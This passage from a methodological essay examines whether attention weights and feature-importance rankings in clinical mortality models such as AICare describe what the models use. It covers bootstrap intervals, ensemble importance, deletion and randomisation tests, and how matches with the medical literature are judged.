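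Ma and colleagues then convert the turning points into target values. They recommend raising albumin above 32 g/L, the higher the better, and systolic pressure to at least 130 mm Hg, beyond which they expect little benefit. This step treats a curve of weights as a curve of risk. The model gives albumin the least weight at the bottom of the V because the value there is neither low enough to be a strong warning nor high enough to be reassuring, so the turning point does not mark the start of a safe range. The median albumin at high-risk visits, those in the last year of life, was 34.3 g/L, so patients were already above the turning point at more than half of these visits.

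Several turning points also lie close to these patients' averages. For haemoglobin, the turning point is 114 g/L and the mean at low-risk visits is 114.6. For urea, the figures are 20 and 20.1 mmol/L. The turning points for diastolic pressure and chloride almost coincide with the means at high-risk visits. The network may therefore give a test more weight when its value is unusual for this hospital, in which case the turning points would shift in a hospital with different patients. Data from Ma and colleagues could provide a rough check. Their haemodialysis patients had an average systolic pressure of about 147 mm Hg before treatment, well above the averages in the peritoneal dialysis group. A turning point well above 130 mm Hg in those patients would suggest that it depends on the cohort, although the extra fluid patients carry before a haemodialysis session could also affect the result.

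The ends of the curves are based on few visits. If albumin values follow a roughly normal distribution, only about a dozen of the 12,000 labelled visits had a result below 23 g/L, where albumin gets more than half of the weight. Some of those visits may belong to the same patient. The curves also mix differences between patients with changes within each patient. Part of the V could come from comparing people whose albumin was always low with people whose albumin was always high, so the V does not show how the weight would change if one patient's albumin rose.

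The system in the 2026 clinician study has a similar display. Zhu and colleagues plot value, weight and predicted risk for a random subset of 100 samples, including all their visits, so that users can compare a patient with the plot and see whether a flagged result fits a general pattern or is an anomaly. If a sample is one patient, the subset from the larger nephrology dataset would contain about 650 visits, with very few at extreme values. Clinicians are most likely to want a comparison for those extreme values.

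### Putting error margins on a profile

Readers need to know how much a cell or a turning point would change with different patients. Resampling the existing patients gives an estimate. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which deals with repeated diagnostic tests on pigs, sets out the steps of a cluster bootstrap. Applied to the cachexia row, it would work as follows:

1. Draw nine patients at random from the nine, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
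2. Take all the visits of every patient drawn and calculate the profile.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

The same procedure works for a turning point if the researcher refits the curve each time. With only nine patients, the interval is rough and tends to be too narrow.

Resampling should be done by whole patient instead of by separate visit, because a patient's visits resemble one another. If the weights at any two of a patient's visits have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 visits by that patient provide about as much information about the group average as one visit each by two patients. Resampling by visit would treat the visits as independent and make the intervals far too narrow.

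Comparing the average weights for two conditions requires an interval for the difference. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against concluding that two averages do not differ because their 95 per cent intervals overlap. Suppose albumin's average weight is 0.30 ± 0.04 for one cause of death and 0.36 ± 0.04 for another. The intervals overlap between 0.32 and 0.34, but the interval for the difference is 0.06 ± 0.057, which just excludes zero.

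Shuffling the condition labels tests whether the average weights differ between causes of death at all. The researcher keeps each patient's weights together, repeatedly reassigns the 261 causes of death at random and recalculates the heatmap each time. If a difference at least as large as the observed one appears in 3 per cent of the shuffles, its p-value is about 0.03. Age could still produce a real difference mostly unrelated to cause of death, for example if patients who died of cancer were older. Shuffling only among patients of similar age would reduce this problem.

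The p-values then need a correction for the number of cells. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 for 144 cells. It guards against even one false finding, but can miss real ones when there are many comparisons. A correction based on the shuffles can miss fewer. In each shuffle, the researcher divides every cell's difference by its standard error and records the largest result in the heatmap. An observed difference, divided by its standard error in the same way, counts as a finding if it exceeds the largest result in 95 per cent of the shuffles. This accounts for the correlations between cells, which are strong here because the weights at each visit sum to one.

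### Averaging over retrained models

Resampling patients shows how much a profile depends on which patients were in the data, but the profile can also vary because of chance in training. A network starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different weights. Researchers can retrain the network several times, calculate the profile from each version, and report the average and the spread.

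Combining the folds of a cross-validation gives each patient weights from only one network, so it can't replace averaging each patient's weights over several networks. Ma and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each cause of death from combined folds. If they did the same for the heatmap, the weights for different cachexia patients, of whom there were nine, may have come from different networks. *AICO* (2025), a study of significance tests for features, suggests from an experiment with five folds that a poor fit in one fold can add noise to the combined results. That experiment used 1.5 million observations, whereas AICare's data cover 656 patients.

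For some measures of importance, it is better to measure a feature's importance once, in an ensemble that averages the models' predictions, than to average the results of separate models. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. One of the measures it uses is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the increase in a model's error when researchers retrain it without the feature.

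A small example shows why the two approaches differ. Suppose the true value is 10, and the best possible prediction without a certain feature is 7. Removing the feature raises the squared error from 0 to 9, so its true importance is 9. Two imperfect models predict 8 and 12 with the feature, and 6 and 8 without it. The first model's squared error rises from 4 to 16 and the second's stays at 4, so their LOCO values are 12 and 0, which average 6. The ensemble predicts 10 with the feature and 7 without it, which gives the correct value of 9.

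Averaging the LOCO values keeps the errors of the individual models, whereas averaging the predictions lets some of those errors cancel. Paillard and colleagues show that, for squared error and apart from sampling noise,

error of the ensemble's LOCO ≈ error of the averaged LOCO × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their predictions. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error to 55 per cent of what averaging the LOCO values gives.

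In simulations with known answers, the ensemble gave more accurate LOCO values and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. An ensemble of ten models explained 62 per cent of the variation, compared with an average of 54 per cent for single models. It also showed more clearly the importance of IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When the researchers instead averaged the importances from the single models, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. For permutation importance, however, theory predicts little gain from the ensemble, because the measure involves only one model and much of that model's error cancels.

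These results do not apply directly to AICare's heatmap. Paillard and colleagues did not study attention weights, and they tested only tabular data, without time series. Each network in an AICare ensemble would also have its own attention weights, with no single set for the ensemble as a whole. Researchers could still measure LOCO on such an ensemble, within each cause of death if the groups were large enough. That would estimate how much a test helps predict death in these patients, which is what someone looking for medical knowledge wants to know. A clinician who wants an explanation of one network's prediction needs that network's importance weights, even if retraining would change them.

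## Testing whether the weights describe what the model uses

Averaging can make an importance profile more precise, but it does not correct weights that misrepresent what the model uses. Researchers therefore need to test the weights against the model before comparing them with medical literature or clinician review.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses a small example to show that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Wang and Wang trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits. Its formula gives the exact contribution of every pixel, so the explanation is faithful. They scored the explanation's plausibility by checking whether the most important pixel lay inside a box around the digit, and it always did. Then they changed the model so that one corner pixel added the same large amount to the score of every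 digit. This left the ranking of the digits unchanged, so accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. The explanation was still exact, but its plausibility score fell from 100 per cent to 0.

The opposite error is harder to notice. Wang and Wang point out that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture, would score well on the same measure despite having no connection to the model. In nephrology, the equivalent would be a fixed list that puts albumin first for every dialysis patient. Many nephrologists would find the list sensible, but they would learn nothing about the network from it.

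*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends checking whether an explanation is stable, then whether it is plausible, and only then whether it is faithful. It argues that an implausible explanation may offer no meaningful insight, regardless of how faithful it is. One of its own examples counts against this order. If a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of an image, a faithful explanation will highlight the background and look implausible. Anyone who discards the explanation for that reason loses evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

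### The dispute over attention

The main debate about whether attention weights are faithful began in natural language processing. In the models studied there, an encoder turns each word into a vector and attention weights determine how much each vector counts, much as in AICare. Two of the test tasks used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. One task was to identify patients with diabetes, and the other was to tell acute from chronic anaemia.

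Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. On the discharge summaries, tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.38 to 0.47, so the rankings agreed on roughly 70 per cent of pairs. The leave-one-out results were similar.

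Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should give different predictions. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), erased the largest attention weight in each text, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. In the vast majority of cases it did not. Several words in a long text can carry the same message, so erasing the weight of one may not change the decision even if the weights are accurate. This weakens the result as evidence against the weights. Serrano and Smith described their results for single weights as tentatively positive for attention.

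Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights of a trained network one text at a time, bypassing the parts of the network that compute them, and had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide a valid explanation even if it isn't the only one.

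They proposed several tests of their own. In one, they forced the network to weight all words equally, to see whether it needed attention. They also gave the learned weights to a much simpler network that reads each word in isolation. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. Finally, they trained an adversary, a network that makes predictions similar to the original's but with weights as different as possible, and tried its weights in the simple network. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

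| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Full network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple network, weights from the full network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Attention helped in both medical tasks, but equal weights did almost as well on two sets of news texts. The learned weights also helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful than the originals for diabetes but just as useful for anaemia, which weakens the defence of attention in the anaemia task.

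*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a later summary of the debate, treats the success of the adversarial training as a sign that attention is not always faithful. Both sides' results varied by dataset, so neither side's conclusion can be applied to AICare without testing the model.

### What separate encoders solve

Some of the disagreement between attention weights and other importance measures arises because the language models' encoders mix information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. A high weight on "waste" may therefore reflect the rest of the sentence. Jain and Wallace repeated their comparison with a simple encoder that handles each word separately. The average tau between attention and gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia, which means the two measures ranked about 84 and 91 per cent of word pairs in the same order. Agreement with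 the leave-one-out scores also improved.

AICare also uses separate encoders for laboratory tests, which addresses the objection that nobody can tell what a weight applies to. However, the 2026 version, and possibly the 2023 one, then mixes the resulting vectors in a self-attention stage, so the objection applies again.

Separate encoders do not rule out alternative weights. In the three-test example used earlier for AICare's formula, albumin, creatinine and potassium had weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. Multiplied by their second numbers (−0.2, 1.5 and 3.0), these add up to 0.78. Weights of 0.43, 0.57 and 0 would give 0.77, and weights of 0.69, 0 and 0.31 would give 0.79. The predicted risk would be nearly the same with all three sets, but creatinine has the largest weight in the second set and no weight in the third. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too, because a trained network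 would have to produce the alternative weights from real patients' results. Researchers can test whether it could by training an adversary for AICare.

The encoders also do nothing about the second number, so a large weight can still go with a small effect on the risk.

### Removing the top-ranked tests

A deletion test compares the weights with the model's behaviour. For AICare, a researcher could replace a patient's albumin series with the cohort average and see how much the predicted risk changes, then do the same for each of the other fifteen measurements. If the weights are faithful, the risk should usually change more when the replaced measurement has a large weight than when it has a small one. Lago and colleagues also describe an incremental version, which removes features one after another in order of importance.

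The drawback is that the altered records may not resemble any patient in the training data, so the prediction may change simply because the input is strange. Wang and Wang demonstrate the problem with an image classifier. Masking random pixels reduced its accuracy faster than masking the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, even though a random ranking does not explain the classifier better.

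One solution is to remove the features from the training data as well and retrain the model. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, using records of 43,005 intensive-care stays. Their models predicted death in hospital from 164 features over the first 24 hours. Only one model, a recurrent network called IMV-LSTM, produced attention weights, and it was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.955.

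For each method of measuring importance, Meng and colleagues took the 10 per cent of each patient's values that the method ranked most important, replaced them with averages, retrained the network and measured its performance. They repeated this for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent, and calculated the area under the performance curve. A lower area means that performance fell faster, so the method had found values that were more useful to the network. The table shows some of the results for IMV-LSTM.

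| Source of the ranking | Area for AUPRC | Area for AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 0.382 | 0.805 |
| Feature ablation | 0.408 | 0.830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.465 | 0.863 |
| Attention weights | 0.533 | 0.892 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.566 | 0.884 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.668 | 0.917 |
| Random order | 0.669 | 0.915 |
| Feature permutation | 0.677 | 0.918 |

Attention did clearly better than a random order, so the weights contained real information, but it came sixth of twelve methods by AUPRC and ninth by AUROC. Feature ablation, which replaces one value at a time and records how the output changes, did much better than attention. So did ArchDetect, which starts from a blank record and inserts one value at a time. Shapley sampling, an approximation of SHAP, was no better than random. It had to divide each prediction among 3,936 inputs (24 hourly values for each of 164 features),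 and a rough approximation may have been too noisy.

Retraining solves one problem but changes what the test measures. If researchers remove albumin, a new network can learn to use other signs of poor nutrition, and its accuracy may hardly fall even if the original network relied heavily on albumin. The result shows how much information the removed values contained that the other inputs lack, whereas a clinician wants to know how the existing network uses those values. Running the test both with and without retraining would be sensible for AICare. A large drop in accuracy in the existing network and a small one after retraining would suggest that the network relies on albumin but could have been trained to predict about as well without it.

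### Randomising the network or planting a signal

Another test replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones and recalculates the explanation. Lago and colleagues point out that an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. If albumin still ranked first in a version of AICare with random parameters, its rank would have to come from the network's design or the distribution of albumin values.

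A heatmap method can pass this test and still not be faithful to the model. Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM, on a model that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. Both methods' heatmaps changed when the researchers disturbed the model or its input. But masking the area Eigen-CAM highlighted left the model's accuracy largely intact, so the model evidently did not need that area. They concluded that a test of faithfulness has to consider accuracy as well as changes in the heatmap.

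Researchers can also test the weights on data where they know which features matter. For example, they could keep AICare's real laboratory results but replace the recorded deaths with simulated ones that depend only on potassium and haemoglobin. After the model is trained on these data, faithful weights should favour those two tests over albumin. If albumin still came first, its rank in the real data would be weak evidence that the model relies on it.

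Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, ran a test of this kind on a small attention network for wearable devices. The network combines four groups of features, which describe heart rhythm, brain activity, movement and speech. In seven simulated scenarios with 360 people each, the average attention weights stayed between 0.249 and 0.251, almost exactly an even split. But the effect of removing a group varied clearly, from lowering the AUROC by as much as 0.041 to leaving it essentially unchanged. The rank correlation between attention and the effect of removal ranged from −0.32 to 0.32 and averaged 0.07.

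The weights clearly failed here, but AICare's might do better. BioSync has a second, linear branch that lets every feature affect the prediction without passing through attention, whereas in AICare only the four baseline features have such a direct route. The BioSync results also show that deletion tests can be imprecise. In the scenarios where Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues knew the true strength of each signal, that strength had an average rank correlation of only 0.37 with the effect of removal.

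In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained four attention models to recognise diabetes in 33,065 participants in a Korean national health survey. They deliberately included a real predictor of known strength, fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose the disease. All four models were accurate, with AUROCs from 0.948 to 0.976, but glucose was not among the six highest-weighted variables in any of them. The amount a person walked was in the top six of all four, and other high-ranking variables included flu vaccination and home ownership. In a conventional comparison of people with and without diabetes, glucose had the second-largest effect, after age.

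These results cast doubt on reading attention weights as medical findings. They are less conclusive about whether the weights describe what the models use, because Kim and colleagues did not remove glucose to see whether the models relied on it. Their treatment of missing data is also a problem. They scaled ordinary values to between 0 and 1 but coded missing ones as 99,999. In a model that multiplies each input by its weight, a number that large could outweigh all the other inputs, so training may have reduced the weights of variables with many missing values, regardless of their medical importance.

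### Correlated tests

A method can describe a model accurately and still give an unstable ranking if several lab tests carry the same information. Suppose two tests always rise and fall together. One network relies only on the first test, which has an importance of 2, while another relies on both equally, so each has an importance of 1. The two networks make identical predictions. If albumin has an importance of 1.5 in both, it ranks second in the network that uses one of the paired tests and first in the network that uses both. Both rankings are correct, but a reader who saw only one might draw a medical conclusion from it.

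Some features in AICare's data, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, may carry overlapping information. Deleting only one of them may therefore have little effect, as with permutation importance. It can also create an unlikely patient, with a very low systolic pressure and an average diastolic one. Deleting both together avoids these problems, but it measures the effect of blood pressure as a whole, not of each reading.

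Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, cite earlier work showing that SHAP, too, can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. They add that dependence between physiological signals can lead different models to pick different groups of features.

### Retrained networks

A network retrained on the same data may be equally accurate but behave differently. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of five medical image datasets and four network designs. The 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Nearly all of them were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best network in their group. Yet the networks in a group gave conflicting predictions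 for 1.2 to 50 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset and design.

Lockfisch and colleagues studied predictions, not importance rankings, but attention weights can vary as well. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their diabetes model from eight different random starts, the attention weights for patients without diabetes varied widely. The weights of a model trained on short film reviews were much more stable.

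Kim and colleagues compared the average weights from the ten folds of their cross-validation. In the two simpler models, the average correlation between folds was 0.01 and 0.10, even though any two folds shared most of their training data. A researcher who looked at a single fold would have reported a ranking that the other folds did not support. In two models that treated the weights as uncertain quantities, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.66. But these models spread their weights almost evenly over the variables and ranked glucose no higher, so agreement between folds does not show that the weights are informative.

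Rankings from post hoc attribution can be more consistent. Meng and colleagues applied ArchDetect to five network designs and compared the 50 most important features in each. Any two designs shared about 40 or more of these features. They consider this similarity necessary for a correct method because they assume there is only one true set of important features. There may be only one such set for the disease, but two networks can reach the same accuracy using different features, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

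Unstable weights make it risky to treat one network's ranking as a fact about patients, but they do not prove that the weights misrepresent what the network uses. A deletion test on each retrained version of AICare would show whether changes in albumin's weight reflect real changes in how the network works.

### Filled-in values

A patient's record can also produce importance for a test that nobody performed. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution. He studied 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete records, and predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. He then hid up to four kinds of data (brain structure, amyloid scans, spinal fluid and genotype), filled the gaps in various ways and calculated Shapley values:

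phantom share = sum of |φ| for the hidden data / sum of |φ| for all the data

The average phantom share was between 12 and 23 per cent across five ways of handling the gaps, and between 28 and 45 per cent when all four kinds of data were missing. Flagging each gap gave the lowest share but did not eliminate the problem. Predictive accuracy was similar for all five approaches, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

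The choice of reference can hide the problem completely. When Kamalov filled gaps with the average and also measured contributions relative to the average, the phantom share was necessarily zero, because the filled-in value and the reference were the same. With a sample of real patients as the reference, the same method of filling gaps gave a phantom share of 18 per cent.

AICare fills in the missing 25 per cent of albumin values and 41 per cent of body weights with the patient's last earlier result. An earlier result contains more information about the patient than an average would, so Kamalov's percentages do not apply directly. But repeated values form a flat line, which the network could treat as stable health even though nobody had taken a new measurement. Ma and colleagues could check for this by comparing the weights and the effects of deletion between visits with a new albumin result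 and visits without one.

### How much attribution methods disagree

If attention weights fail these tests, post hoc attribution is the obvious alternative, but its methods often disagree with each other. Brankovic and colleagues compared explanations of models built on records from two Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted whether children would be readmitted within 30 days, and the other predicted whether adults would deteriorate within eight hours. They listed the five most important features according to each of SHAP, the coefficients of a regression model, and Deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers.

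| Methods compared | Shared top-five features, readmission | Shared top-five features, deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and regression coefficients | 3 | 2 |
| SHAP and Deep Taylor | 1 | 2 |
| Regression coefficients and Deep Taylor | 2 | 1 |

SHAP, Deep Taylor and the regression all ranked the number of previous hospital stays as the best predictor of readmission. For deterioration, SHAP and the regression ranked length of stay first, while Deep Taylor ranked the patient's level of consciousness first. This comparison probably overstates the disagreement between the methods, because Brankovic and colleagues used them to explain different kinds of model, and some of the differences may come from the models themselves.

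Comparisons within a single model avoid this complication. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, with an average difference in tau of more than 0.2. Meng and colleagues also compared methods on a single network, IMV-LSTM, and the methods ranged from very effective to no better than chance.

Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to a risk score for every g/L by which albumin falls below 40. The gradient has the same magnitude, 0.1 per g/L, for every patient. A method that measures contributions relative to an albumin of 40 would assign zero to a patient whose albumin is 40. The gradient measures how sensitive the model is to albumin, while the contribution measures how much albumin moved that patient's score. Wang and Wang argue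 that a metric is a fair test of an explanation only if both serve the same goal.

When researchers have a dozen rankings from different methods, at least one is likely to resemble the medical literature, and choosing it for that reason would make the later comparison circular. Meng and colleagues avoided this by selecting ArchDetect for its performance in the deletion test before they compared its ranking with medical knowledge.

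## Comparing the weights with published medical research

Researchers usually compare a ranking with the medical literature by taking the features with the largest weights, searching for publications that link each one to the outcome, and reporting a match if they find any. They can do this without recording how they searched or looking up the lowest-ranked features.

### Thirteen diseases, all with a match

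Le and Ton (2025), in *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care*, applied this procedure to 13 chronic diseases. Their data came from a 2023 US telephone survey in which 154,475 people gave complete answers to 38 questions about their health, habits and circumstances. The inputs did not include laboratory tests or, surprisingly, age. They trained a network for each disease, calculated SHAP values for 500 randomly chosen people, and listed the three most influential features. They left out three answers about general and physical health because poor health is more likely a consequence of chronic disease than a cause.

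Le and Ton report that the medical literature supports every feature on their list, and conclude that the approach "can be broadly trusted for chronic disease prediction". Some of the matches are sound, such as smoking for chronic bronchitis and body weight for diabetes. Others depend on how a feature is interpreted. Employment was in the top three for 11 diseases and came first for eight of them. Le and Ton interpret it as a sign of age, because retired people had these diseases much more often than students did, and they interpret marital status the same way for two diseases. For a third of the 39 places in their ranking, the supporting research is therefore about ageing. The networks may well have used employment as a substitute for age, but people could also answer "unable to work", which illness could explain. Nobody tested how much of employment's influence came from each answer.

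Difficulty walking ranked third for stroke. Le and Ton match it with research showing that physical activity lowers the risk of stroke. But strokes also leave many people with difficulty walking, and Le and Ton had excluded general health for this kind of reason.

Education was among the top three features for both non-melanoma skin cancer and other cancers. For skin cancer, the paper cites a study linking higher socioeconomic development to more disease. For other cancers, it cites a review linking lower socioeconomic status to more colorectal cancer. The paper does not report whether education raised or lowered the predictions, so a link in either direction could count as a match.

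A few references do not support the claims they are cited for. The paper cited for alcohol and kidney disease is, judging by its title, about perfluoroalkyl chemicals. It may have been confused with another paper by the same researchers. For heart disease, Le and Ton report that incidence is two to three times higher at ages 35 to 64 than at ages 65 to 94, which as printed contradicts their point about ageing. They cite no publication for the influence of sex on heart disease, although sex ranked second for both heart attack and coronary heart disease.

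The matches also did not distinguish better models from worse ones. The network for coronary heart disease identified 76 per cent of the people who had it and the network for asthma only 54 per cent, yet both passed the literature check. Le and Ton's conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own caution that agreement with the literature doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, because a model can reproduce existing biases such as the under-recognition of heart disease in women.

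### The same reasoning in 2026

Several newer papers argue similarly. *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2026) reports SHAP rankings that include established markers of severe sepsis, such as liver enzymes and platelets, as well as "less traditional but clinically plausible" features, such as sodium and eosinophils (a type of white blood cell). It takes both as evidence that the model is clinically coherent. Few rankings could count against the model if familiar features are taken to confirm it and unfamiliar ones to show how detailed it is.

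Oded and Shahar (2026), in *INTERVenE*, predicted complications in intensive-care patients with diabetes. Very low albumin contributed most to predictions of death, and they call it a well-established mortality marker without citing a study. They interpret rising bicarbonate, which also ranked high, as a sign of failing acid–base balance. Bicarbonate falls when acid builds up in the blood, so falling bicarbonate would fit this explanation at least as well. They state that their scores describe the fitted model, not the patient's physiology.

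Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*. They checked the direction of every feature's effect as well as its rank, and found that all eight agreed with clinical evidence. They call this "face validity". They then tested the model on 1.29 million people from the same US survey series that Le and Ton used. Its AUROC was 0.742 for adults under 40 but only 0.607 for those aged 60 and over. Among people with the highest predicted risks, it overestimated the risk by 10 to 15 percentage points. Age was the model's most important feature and had the expected effect, so the comparison with clinical evidence did not reveal either problem. Part of the drop in AUROC may come from the model's reliance on age, which varies less within an age group and so is less useful for telling its members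 apart.

### AICare's turning points and the reference ranges

Unlike these papers, the AICare paper compares numbers as well as feature names. Ma and colleagues set each measurement's turning point beside the reference range for ordinary outpatients and note how well the two agree.

| Measurement | AICare's recommendation | Reference range | Share of the range that meets the recommendation | Mark |
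|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin (g/L) | above 32 | 40–55 | 100% | consistent |
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | at least 114 | 115–150 | 100% | consistent |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | above 96 | 96–106 | 100% | consistent |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | at most 16 | 0.5–10 | 100% | consistent |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | at least 135.5 | 135–145 | 95% | consistent |
| Glucose (mmol/L) | at most 6 | 3.9–6.1 | 95% | consistent |
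| Potassium (mmol/L) | at least 4 | 3.5–5.5 | 75% | consistent |
| Diastolic pressure (mm Hg) | above 70 | 60–80 | 50% | partly |
| Calcium (mmol/L) | at least 2.5 | 2.25–2.75 | 50% | partly |
| Carbon dioxide combining power (mmol/L) | at least 25 | 20–29 | 44% | partly |
| Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | at least 130 | 100–120 | 0% | inconsistent |
| Creatinine (μmol/L) | at least 900 | 62–115 | 0% | inconsistent |
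| Urea (mmol/L) | at least 20 | 3.1–9 | 0% | inconsistent |
| Phosphorus (mmol/L) | at least 1.5 | 1.1–1.3 | 0% | inconsistent |

Body weight has no reference range and white blood cell count has no turning point, so these two have no mark.

Ma and colleagues define only the middle mark, "partly consistent", which means that the recommendation and the reference range overlap to some extent. By that definition, sodium, glucose and potassium should also be partly consistent, since some of their normal values fall outside the recommendation. The percentages are not in the original table but can be calculated from its figures. They suggest that a measurement counts as consistent if about three quarters or more of the reference range meets the recommendation, and as inconsistent if none of it does.

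This rule is lenient because most of the recommendations have only one limit. "Above 32 g/L" counts as consistent with an albumin range of 40 to 55 because every value in that range is above 32. A turning point of 20, or even 5, would also have counted as consistent. Albumin between 32 and 40 meets the recommendation but is below normal. The recommendation for potassium has a minimum but no maximum, although very high potassium can cause fatal heart rhythms.

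Measuring the distance between each turning point and the nearest limit of the reference range would be more informative. The two coincide for chloride and are very close for sodium, glucose and haemoglobin. For albumin they are 8 g/L apart, more than half the width of the reference range. Even the close matches need careful interpretation, because the turning points for chloride and haemoglobin also nearly coincide with average values in AICare's data.

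The model's findings for systolic pressure and creatinine disagree with the reference ranges, but Ma and colleagues describe both findings as consistent with a second standard, studies of dialysis patients. Those studies are the better standard, since normal ranges describe people with working kidneys. However, a finding can pass by meeting either standard. If a meaningless turning point had an even chance of agreeing with each standard, and the two were independent, it would agree with at least one 75 per cent of the time.

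Many of the cited studies support the direction of a finding but not its value. For creatinine, Ma and colleagues cite research in which patients with low levels did worse than a comparison group at 707–815 μmol/L. This supports a link between low creatinine and death, but not a target of 900. For diastolic pressure, they cite a study of 7,335 Chinese patients on peritoneal dialysis in which mortality was lowest at 77 mm Hg. That is close to AICare's turning point of 70, but mortality in the study was higher above 77, while AICare's predicted risk keeps falling as the pressure rises toward 120. For haemoglobin, they cite guidelines against using anaemia drugs to keep the level above 110 g/L, while AICare recommends at least 114. A patient could reach 114 without these drugs, but a clinician following the recommendation might well prescribe them.

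### How often a random ranking would match

A match means little if most rankings would produce one. Suppose that a model has N features, that published research supports K of them, and that a researcher checks the top n. If the ranking had nothing to do with medicine, the number of supported features among the top n would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement:

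P(x supported) = C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a complete match, x equals n and the formula reduces to C(K, n) / C(N, n).

AICare's 16 measurements can form 4,368 different top fives. If the literature supports 12 of the measurements, 792 of these top fives contain only supported ones, so a random ranking would match the literature completely 18 per cent of the time. The table shows how strongly this percentage depends on K.

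| Measurements with support, out of 16 | All of a random top five supported | At least four of the five supported |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 100% |
| 12 | 18% | 63% |
| 9 | 3% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 4% |

Researchers who look up only the top features do not learn K, so they cannot tell which row applies to them. K is probably high for AICare, even though Ma and colleagues emphasise that no medical expert selected the features by hand. They discarded features with many missing values, which left mainly the tests that clinicians order at most visits. Clinicians order these tests because they already consider them important, and researchers have had plenty of data for studying them.

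The same calculation partly supports Le and Ton. After their exclusions, 35 features could appear in each top three. If the literature supported 28 of the 35 for every disease, a random top three would match completely half the time, but 13 complete matches in a row would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. If it supported 34 of the 35, 13 in a row would happen 31 per cent of the time. The true probabilities are higher because the 13 rankings are not independent, since employment appears in most of them. Still, luck alone is an unlikely explanation unless Le and Ton could have found support for almost any feature. Their treatment of employment and education suggests they could have found it for many features. But the sensible matches for smoking and body weight suggest the rankings also contain real information.

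### Why supporting studies are easy to find

Researchers who search the literature after seeing the ranking know which features need support. If the first search finds nothing, they can try another population, a related outcome or a broader interpretation of the feature. For diastolic pressure, Ma and colleagues cite studies of haemodialysis and chronic kidney disease as well as peritoneal dialysis. Le and Ton interpret having a personal doctor as a sign of income and cite a study linking low income to kidney disease. Each of these choices may be reasonable, but every additional option makes it easier to find support for a meaningless ranking.

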